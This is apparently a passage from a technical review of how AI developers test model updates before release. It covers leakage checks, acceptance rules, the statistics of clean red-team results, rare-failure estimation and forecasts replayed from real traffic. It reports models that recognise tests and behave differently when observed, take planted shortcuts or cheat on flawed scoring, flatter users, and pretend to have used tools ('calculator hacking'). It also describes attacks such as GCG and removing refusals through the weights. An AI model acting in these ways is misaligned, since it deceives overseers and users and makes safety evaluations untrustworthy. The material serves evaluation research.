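| Option letter | 0.7–1.0% | 9.9–30.5% | 1.1–2.5% |
| Final answer to a mathematics problem | 4.0–6.8% | 8.0–16.1% | 4.1–12.5% |
| Short factual answer | 4.6–5.2% | 31–61% | 9.8–26.4% |
| Chat reply of up to 256 tokens | 11.4–21.4% | 42.2–51.3% | 23.3–31.9% |

For the chat replies, a larger Qwen model judged whether the new reply had substantially the same content as the old one. Re-batching alone changed the substance of 11 to 21 percent of replies, so even an unchanged model would fail a test with a 5 or 10 percent limit. No update passed at either limit. Longer replies leave more places where a rounding difference can change the text that follows. Usama and Qadir did not compare the judge's decisions with those of people, so some of the apparent changes may be the judge's errors.

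Software that gives the same output at every batch size would remove much of this noise. Evaluators could also reduce each reply to a simple decision, such as whether it endorses the user's plan, and compare those decisions. Until such a method works, this kind of certificate cannot cover the setting where GPT-4o's flattery appeared.

### Tests for accepting or rejecting an update

Leakage shows where an update had an effect, but a release decision also depends on whether the new version is worse. Researchers have proposed several tests for whether it is worse, which differ in their guarantees and assumptions.

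#### Labelling only disagreements

Measuring accuracy on live traffic usually requires people to label the correct answers, which is expensive. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, runs both versions on the same inputs and labels only a sample of those on which they disagree. When the versions give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so accuracy cannot fall by more than the disagreement rate. If an operator will tolerate a loss of one percentage point and the disagreement rate is clearly below 1 percent, it can approve the update without any labels.

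In replayed trials, 56 percent of harmless updates passed this way. Those with disagreement above 1 percent needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when inputs were labelled at random. The method guarantees that average accuracy has not fallen by more than the tolerance, with a fixed risk of error however often the operator checks. This assumes that traffic stays stable and that the choice of what to label does not depend on whether the answer was wrong. Labelling the cases that users complained about would break the second assumption. The language models in the trials had at most 1.4 billion parameters and did classification tasks. The guarantee does not cover chat replies scored by a judge.

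#### Checking each group separately

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, test an update separately on slices of traffic, such as languages or groups of customers. The operator keeps the old version unless every slice passes. Much depends on what counts as passing. Let d be the measured change in score, m the margin of error and t the loss that the operator will tolerate. Two possible rules are:

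no harm detected: d + m ≥ −t

harm ruled out: d − m ≥ −t

Suppose that a small test finds a loss of 8 points with a margin of error of 16, and the operator tolerates a loss of 5. One rule rejects an update only if the whole range of error is beyond the tolerated loss. It approves this update, because the top of the range is −8 + 16 = 8, which is above −5. A second rule approves an update only if the whole range is within the tolerated loss. It rejects this update, because the bottom of the range is −8 − 16 = −24. Smaller tests have larger margins of error, which makes the first rule easier to pass. In one simulation with 32 slices, the loss on one slice was just beyond the tolerated level. The first rule released the harmful update in 99.7 percent of trials and the second in 2.6 percent.

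The second rule requires a lot of data. Zhang, Wu and Qian tried it on small networks that read handwritten digits, with about 36 test examples per digit and a tolerance of 3 points. The rule rejected every candidate, even though some had higher average accuracy than the old version. By their formula for scores between 0 and 1, the margin of error with 36 examples is about 41 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take roughly 6,700 examples per slice. The guarantee covers only slices the operator defined in advance, and it assumes independent, representative examples of each. New correct answers can still offset negative flips within a slice.

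#### Correcting for lucky candidates

An operator that tests many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score is likely to overestimate that candidate's quality, because the highest score is partly luck. In another simulation by Zhang, Wu and Qian, testing 100 harmful candidates on the same data led to a harmful release in 97.5 percent of trials, although each test had a 5 percent risk of error. OpenAI chose its April 2025 update from many versions.

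*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tests each candidate update on data that was not used to choose it. The procedure splits the labelled data into three parts, chooses a candidate using two and tests it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It accepts an update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds half a point. When Sunaryono accepted every update with a measured gain, 12.5 to 25.6 percent of the accepted updates brought no improvement on new data. With BRIDGE, the figure was at most 1.7 percent.

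The method's formal guarantee limits the average share of false improvements over many tasks, if the tasks are drawn independently from one population. It does not show that any particular update is safe. Sunaryono tested the method on tabular and clinical prediction models, so its performance on language models is unknown.

Tolerated losses can also add up from one update to the next. Ten updates that each lower the score by slightly less than one point could all pass a test with a one-point tolerance, yet together lower it by almost ten points. Zhang, Wu and Qian suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference version, which would reveal the total loss.

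#### Tests set by the customer

A company that builds on someone else's model can run its own tests. Chishti and colleagues propose that the company write a contract that specifies how the model must behave, group its test prompts by risk, and hold back an update if any group misses its threshold. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95 percent of its database tests, format all structured data correctly and produce no security violations.

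Chishti and colleagues tried the approach by hand on seven Claude models, using 25 prompts and running each three to five times. Database and login code stayed stable, but several newer models failed tasks that required JSON, a standard data format. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected an unannounced change to the infrastructure, but chance could also explain it, because a prompt that fails one time in five has a 33 percent chance of passing five runs in a row.

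The method has no statistical guarantee, and Chishti and colleagues set their thresholds by intuition, but it tests what the customer needs, including formatting that a general benchmark may ignore. The customer can hold back an update only if the old version remains available. A documented snapshot allows this, but a customer using an alias may discover the failure only after the operator has switched models.

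## What a clean evaluation or red-team exercise can prove

Tests for accepting or rejecting an update rely mostly on scores, and nobody can score a failure they have not thought of. OpenAI's launch tests in April 2025 had no score for sycophancy, so even perfect results would have been no evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that because people write benchmarks, benchmarks cover only risks that people have already imagined and learned to measure.

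*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) adds that such tests miss unexpected changes between revisions of a model. It compares two methods for finding those changes without specifying them in advance. One uses a sparse autoencoder, the tool used in the persona research described earlier, and the other uses a language model. They performed about equally well, although the language model tended to find more abstract differences. Either method can find a change that nobody thought to look for, but only if the prompts elicit it.

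Testers check for other failures but can miss them because they are rare or slight. According to Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, standard evaluations often miss rare behaviours introduced by training, and users find them after release. A test's chance of catching such a failure depends largely on how many prompts it contains.

### How many prompts it takes to see a small decline

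Suppose that a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests, as Anthropic's routing fault did at first, and turns half of those answers from right to wrong. A score of 80 percent then falls by 0.4 points. On a test of 500 prompts, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in a score) is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 points, more than four times the fall. The difference between two versions is noisier still, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, because both scores vary.

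To plan a more reliable test, an operator might accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call the test's power. If each version answers its own random sample of prompts, the number each needs is about

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the score, d is the fall, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates. A fall of 0.4 points takes about 157,000 prompts per version. A fall of 3 points, about the size of the drop that Anthropic traced to its word limits, takes about 2,800.

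Giving both versions the same prompts, as in McNemar's test, reduces these numbers because neither version can get an easier set. Only answers that switch between right and wrong then matter. If s is the share that switch in either direction, the requirement is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × s / d².

| Comparison | Prompts to detect a 0.4-point fall | Prompts to detect a 3-point fall |
|---|---|---|
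| Different prompts for each version | 157,000 | 2,800 |
| Same prompts, 17% of answers switch | 83,000 | 1,500 |
| Same prompts, 7% of answers switch | 34,000 | 600 |
| Same prompts, only the fault changes answers | 2,000 | 260 |

Pairing therefore helps most when little else has changed. The 17 percent comes from the earlier example, in which 170 of 1,000 answers changed. An ordinary update may change that many answers for harmless reasons, and each change makes the fault harder to detect.

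Safety benchmarks have the same problem. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how reliably eight widely used test suites could distinguish a model that gives harmful answers 1 percent of the time from one that does so half as often. Their power, or chance of detecting this difference, ranged from 14.9 to 59.3 percent. AdvBench, with 520 requests, had 22.6 percent. An unpaired comparison would need about 3,700 prompts per model to reach 80 percent power.

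### What zero failures rule out

The calculation used earlier to rule out leakage also works for failures. The chance of n trials without a failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, drops to 5 percent when the failure rate p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. For a clean run on AdvBench, that upper limit is 0.57 percent, or one in 174. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 failures.

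An evaluation with no failures doesn't show that a model's failure rate is zero. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, it could still misgrade as often as about once in 930 runs.

A clean result is even weaker evidence that an update has made nothing worse. Suppose the old version fails once in 100,000 requests and the new one once in 10,000. On 2,000 prompts, the old version has a 98 percent chance of showing no failures and the new one an 82 percent chance. The operator would probably see no failures from either version, although the failure rate had risen tenfold.

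### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur measures the strength of a clean result by comparing two hypotheses, a higher failure rate pᵤ and an acceptable one pₛ. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing no failures under the first, divided by the chance under the second:

Λ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the odds of the higher rate before the test by Λ gives the odds after it. For 520 prompts and rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, Λ is 0.77, so someone who had considered the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only slightly, from 50 to 44 percent.

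The same formula gives the number of prompts needed to reduce the odds to a chosen fraction τ. If the acceptable rate is r times the higher one,

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)] ≈ −ln τ / [pᵤ(1 − r)].

The right τ depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, τ should be 0.01. The table gives the number of prompts required when the acceptable rate is half the higher rate.

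| Higher failure rate | To halve the odds | To cut them to a tenth | To cut them to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

An operator's budget therefore limits how low a failure rate a clean result can help rule out. With at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Choosing a much lower acceptable rate at best halves the number of prompts needed, since the factor 1 − r can only rise from 0.5 to 1. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm has a rate below this limit, because nobody has good estimates of the true rates. If one does, the operator needs another kind of evidence, because a bigger benchmark of the same kind would exceed that budget.

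#### A clean sheet against one failure

Kaur also argues that a clean sheet can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. For a single failure in n trials, the likelihood ratio is (1/r) × [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ⁻¹. With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Higher failure rate | Effect of no failures on the odds | Effect of one failure on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | × 0.07 | × 0.15 |
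| 0.2% | × 0.59 | × 1.19 |
| 0.1% | × 0.77 | × 1.54 |
| 0.01% | × 0.97 | × 1.95 |

A clean sheet is stronger evidence than a single failure when the higher failure rate is 0.2 percent, but weaker when that rate is 0.1 percent or below. The 1 percent row is the easiest to misread because both results there favour the safer hypothesis. A model with a 1 percent failure rate would fail about five times in 520 trials, so one failure is fewer than expected. Kaur's example of a clean sheet carrying 1.4 times the evidence of one failure comes from this row. A clean sheet outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only when that rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent.

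A reproducible failure proves that the model can produce the harmful output, but no number of clean trials can rule that out. For harms where one instance would be a disaster, whether the model can produce the output at all may matter more than how often it does.

### Overlapping trials and unreliable judges

These calculations assume independent trials, but benchmarks often contain families of similar prompts that tend to succeed or fail together. A rough correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 274 independent ones. The rule of three would then give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.1 percent instead of 0.57.

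Faults outside the model can do more to undermine the assumption that prompts are independent trials. Anthropic's faulty routing in 2025 was sticky, meaning that once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. A tester who sent 500 prompts in one session might therefore have reached the wrong servers almost every time or not at all, which would make the test closer to one independent trial than to 500.

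Published results don't always make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that lead to harmful behaviour but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

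Kaur's results also hold only for a fixed scoring rule, and the choice of rule can matter. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The responses came from the GCG attack, which adds optimised text to a harmful request. The attack's measured success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, depending on the evaluator and the model. The classifier from HarmBench, another safety benchmark, rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable (4.4 percent, against 1.9 for Llama 3), while OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable (7.7 percent, against 3.5 for Llama 2).

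Some of this was real disagreement about harm, such as whether an absurd fake news story counts, and some was plain error. OpenAI's tool flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that a human annotator considered harmless, and 32 of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The cutoff also affected the results. One judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6 percent, while counting only 5s gave 1.3 percent. The human labels came from one person, so they are only a reference point.

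An operator can avoid false comparisons by scoring both versions with the same judge, but that judge can still miss harm. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 responses that the annotator labelled harmful. If a judge catches only 27 of every 48 failures, a clean run of 520 prompts is still consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 1 percent, nearly twice the rule-of-three limit.

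### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack is evidence of safety only if it would have succeeded more often on an unsafe model. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-team campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe change by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

In an illustration from Kaur, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, so its failure cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. A passive benchmark distinguishing failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent would need about 4,400 prompts to match that. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds only to two-thirds, even though its success rate against unsafe models, which red teams tend to advertise, is still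 90 percent. Even five independent failures of this less discriminating campaign are weaker evidence than one failure of the first.

To estimate q₁, a red team can attack a model known to have the fault, which Kaur calls a positive control. For updates, this could be a withdrawn version. If a team cannot find the flattery in the GPT-4o version that OpenAI rolled back, its failure to find flattery in a new version is little evidence that the new version lacks it. The team also has to count each campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply. A second trial means starting again, preferably with a different person.

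#### Why a search for misuse misses everyday faults

The formula explains why a red team that looks for malicious misuse can miss a fault that ordinary users encounter immediately. A team that tries to extract bomb-making instructions will probably succeed about as often against a flattering model as against a candid one. In that case q₁ equals q₀, the ratio is 1, and a failed attack provides no evidence about whether the model flatters users.

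The two groups also use the system differently. An attacker writes unusual prompts to get forbidden answers, and would not count praise for a bad business plan as a success because it is not forbidden. The deletion of Claude Code's reasoning affected people who returned to a long session after a break, which an attacker has no particular reason to do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that current practice concentrates on flaws in the model and neglects how it interacts with users, other software and its surroundings. It recommends that legal, policy and subject experts join the technical staff in asking what could go wrong under real conditions. The paper does not measure how many more faults such a team would find, but the incidents described earlier fit its diagnosis.

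#### How much red teams differ

Red teams testing the same model can get very different results. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an automated method found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at 3.9 times the rate of human experts with the same number of queries. The result covers one model, and some of the gap may reflect how well those particular experts worked. Without its requirements for variety, the method repeated similar attacks and neglected whole categories of harm.

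Red-team results also depend on how much access testers have to the model. Wan and colleagues also tried an attack that disables refusals inside the model, which requires access to the weights. Its success rate was 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's, depending on the model and the evaluator.

Repeating the same request can have a similar effect. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74.0 percent of requests. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0 to 27.1 percent.

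Harmless rewording also changed the chance of a harmful answer. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes harmfully, but a 19 percent chance with the most effective of 25 paraphrases. A red team that tries each request once, in one wording, can easily miss such a failure.

Red-teaming also cannot show how often a failure will occur in ordinary use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that an automated attacker concentrates on prompts that cause failures, so its success rate depends on how it searches.

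### Estimating failures too rare to count

Researchers have developed ways to estimate the rate of rare failures without waiting for them to happen. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, in which they alter a model's activations to create an unsafe copy that fails more often, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If 20 percent of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each one, the original's estimated failure rate is 0.20 / 2,000, or one in 10,000.

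The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, and the tests covered single exchanges with fairly small models that do not reason before answering.

#### Extrapolating to more users

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues forecast how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to produce a harmful answer. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p of a harmful answer, even if no harmful answer has appeared. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each one is. They then extend the line to get the forecast.

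Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend is a straight line on this scale, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts. It would be 2.67 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for the worst in 100,000, which is about a 1.7 percent chance of a harmful answer.

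In experiments on Claude models, the forecast of the worst prompt's risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, while a simpler method that assumed a bell curve did so 72 percent of the time. The deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, and both drew their prompts from the same source.

The forecast can fail when real use includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried, in one example by a factor of about 60. They propose training the model so that its risks follow the line more closely, which reduced the squared error on these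 prompts by a factor of 3.2. However, this training would be another update, and the operator would have to test it for side effects too.

#### Working without access to the weights

Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of rare failures using only a model's replies. Their method finds the prompts with the worst replies, searches near them for worse ones, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, a failure that appears after four rounds has a probability of around 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. They tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to estimate how often the models produce extremely long or repetitive output, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts are random strings of tokens from another model's vocabulary. The probabilities are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates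 in real use.

#### Comparing versions before and after fine-tuning

ALE, a method from Reichherzer and colleagues, comes closest to what an operator needs after an update because it estimates a failure rate before and after fine-tuning. It assumes that the fine-tuning was meant to make the failure rarer. ALE reverses the change that training made to the token probabilities, continues past the old version until failures become common, then measures the rate there and extrapolates back to both versions. Suppose that 10 percent of answers fail four steps beyond the old version, and that the rate falls tenfold with each step back. The old version would then fail once in 100,000 answers, and the new version, one step further back, once in a million.

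Reichherzer and colleagues mostly tested this on code with security flaws, such as a password check whose running time leaks information. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they found by direct counting. Each set of estimates used 1,024 labelled answers, plus a larger number of unlabelled ones to decide where to measure. Direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of answers for the rarest failures.

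Most of the misses were modest, but one estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high. Importance sampling did worse when the exaggerated model failed in different ways from the real one, and one of its estimates was nearly 80 times too low. All the results come from one model, Qwen3-8B, on short programming tasks. ALE also needs the full token probabilities of both versions, which developers have but customers usually do not. It also needs a program or judge that recognises the failure, so it can measure only regressions that someone already suspects.

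## Why behaviour under test differs from behaviour in use

Most test sets are not random samples of what users will ask, although sample size calculations assume they are. Their prompts are harder than ordinary ones, their conversations are shorter, and models can often recognise them as tests. Even a test large enough to detect a regression can therefore give misleading results about what users will see.

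### Prompts that users rarely send

Operators test models on prompts that are likely to cause trouble, because ordinary traffic contains so little of it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, gives safety scores on difficult examples from real conversations, built around cases that existing models handled badly, and states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content on 6.7 percent of such difficult prompts, but in only about 0.11 percent of its replies to real users.

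Inflated failure rates in testing matter because they often do not rise and fall with the rates in real use. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, failures on the test prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. None of the four models that Williams and colleagues compared failed on the extremism prompts. In real use, extremist replies became more common in two of the three updates, although they remained very rare.

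A test built from an old model's failures also overstates how much the next model has improved. Suppose two versions each fail in 1 percent of conversations, but in unrelated ones. On a test of the old version's failures, the old version will fail nearly every time and the new one about once in a hundred, even though users are no better off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a related effect in its jailbreak tests. Earlier models refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI expected because the attacks had been designed to beat earlier models.

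### Short tests and long conversations

Many tests score a single reply. In a long conversation, the model reads its own earlier replies before writing the next one, so a flattering remark in the third turn influences the fourth. Memory can carry this influence into later conversations. A test that starts with no history cannot detect either effect.

The August update to ChatGPT shows how much the length of a test can matter. On fixed prompts about self-harm, 93.4 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were acceptable, almost the same as the previous model's 93.7 percent. OpenAI also ran simulated conversations, in which an artificial user reacts to each reply and every reply counts towards the score. In these conversations, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7 to 90.1 percent, a statistically significant regression. Yet a trial with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies,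 and OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity. The simulated conversations were closer to real use in length, but the simulated users were deliberately adversarial.

Agents that work alone for hours pose the same problem. After the failures of its model for long-running tasks, OpenAI concluded that evaluations are most useful when they match the mix and length of real tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

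Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. To measure the ability, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, and misclassified 5.38 percent of real conversations as tests. Most of the clues were obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it misjudged came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

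A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested. In tests for scheming and cheating, the model explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.018 percent in real traffic. Metagaming, OpenAI's word for reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, appeared in 62 to 76 percent of cases in those tests and 0.12 percent of real traffic.

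Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that every model it examined distinguishes between tests and real use in at least some layers of its network.

#### Whether recognition changes behaviour

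When a model recognises that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in use, or it may behave worse because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026).

Models that remark on being in a test also tend to refuse more requests, which inflates their safety scores, according to research reviewed in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). This is only a correlation, since a blatantly harmful prompt could prompt both the remark and the refusal. Experiments that alter awareness directly are more informative, but they disagree. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several of them:

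- Abdelnabi and Salem strengthened or weakened awareness inside the model. This changed safety-related behaviour, by an amount and in a direction that varied between models.
- Schoen and colleagues added or removed reasoning about being in a test, which changed how often models took covert actions.
- Knecht and colleagues made a similar change to open-weight reasoning models and found small effects at most.

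One possible reason for the disagreement is that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that Nayan and colleagues found these abilities vary independently.

A model's belief about what a test measures may affect its behaviour more than whether it recognises the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six OpenAI models in the study behaved less safely in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions.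 A model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might well ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

An update can also change a model's awareness of being tested, which makes it harder for an operator to compare two versions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment that gave two successive Anthropic models a task with a planted shortcut. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34 percent. With one added line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figures were 53 and 7 percent. The newer model's apparent improvement was therefore 23 points without the line and 46 with it. In a separate task that had exploitable flaws in its scoring but no planted shortcut, Fable 5.2 still cheated.

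Operators rarely publish enough to correct for the difference between behaviour under test and behaviour in use. In 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a model released alongside Fable 5.2, automated analysis of the model's internal state linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

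Outside evaluators have started to discount their own clean results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1 percent of samples at its second-highest effort setting and 50.6 percent at the highest. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because Apollo had only three days to test the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports another case in which an evaluator refused to issue an assessment.

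### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation tries to make a test resemble real use by taking its prompts from there. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, describe five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
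3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the language model that grades the replies, and count how often each kind occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, use the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

If the grader flags 20 replies out of 100,000 for inventing search results, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. The candidate model also receives an ordinary user's request, which contains little to suggest a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of simulated conversations as tests, close to the figure for real ones.

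The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about tools. The list included two problems related to sycophancy, encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions, but not sycophancy itself.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was public by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes used to check the forecasts. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 long after their release.

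#### How good the forecasts were

Across the three updates, 13 rates of disallowed content that also had a conventional test changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 percent), while the conventional tests, made up of difficult prompts, predicted seven (54 percent). Three of the conventional tests' six misses came from the extremism prompts, which showed no change in any update because no model failed them. When the team also included misalignment, such as deceiving users, replay predicted the direction of 84 percent of the large changes.

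Forecasting the actual rate was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real figure, with a median error of 1.5. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
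| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI would have had warning from the forecast that the rate of lying about tools was about to triple. The method predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, one of the categories closest to GPT-4o's flattery, but the rate rose by a factor of 2.5.

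Overall, replay did no better than assuming that nothing would change. It was more accurate than the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 categories, but not on the average score that the team had chosen in advance. Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rate was already a close estimate for those categories.

Replay was closer than a forecast of no change in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours replay, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in all of these categories. An operator also cannot know beforehand which categories will change that much. Replay is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than for measuring rates precisely.

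Replay gave better forecasts of the rate than the conventional tests did for six of nine kinds of disallowed content. After seeing the outcomes, the team discovered that an error had made the conventional forecasts look worse than they were. Correcting it weakened the evidence for replay, raising the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047, and the team no longer treats that result as confirmation.

#### Calculator hacking

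Replay is also meant to find faults that nobody has thought to test for. GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking: the model used its web browser to do arithmetic but behaved as if it had searched for information. A training bug caused this by rewarding superficial use of the web tool. When the team later replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, its automated audit detected the behaviour, so the method would have exposed it before release.

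This is an advantage over a fixed set of test questions, but the evidence for it comes from one fairly common fault that OpenAI already knew about. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in the conversations with GPT-5.4. It was likely to find only kinds that occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming it detected every kind that appeared ten or more times in the sample.

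The same habit produced the study's largest error. The team forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The team also predicted that the habit would be less common than in GPT-5.2, when in fact it became more common.

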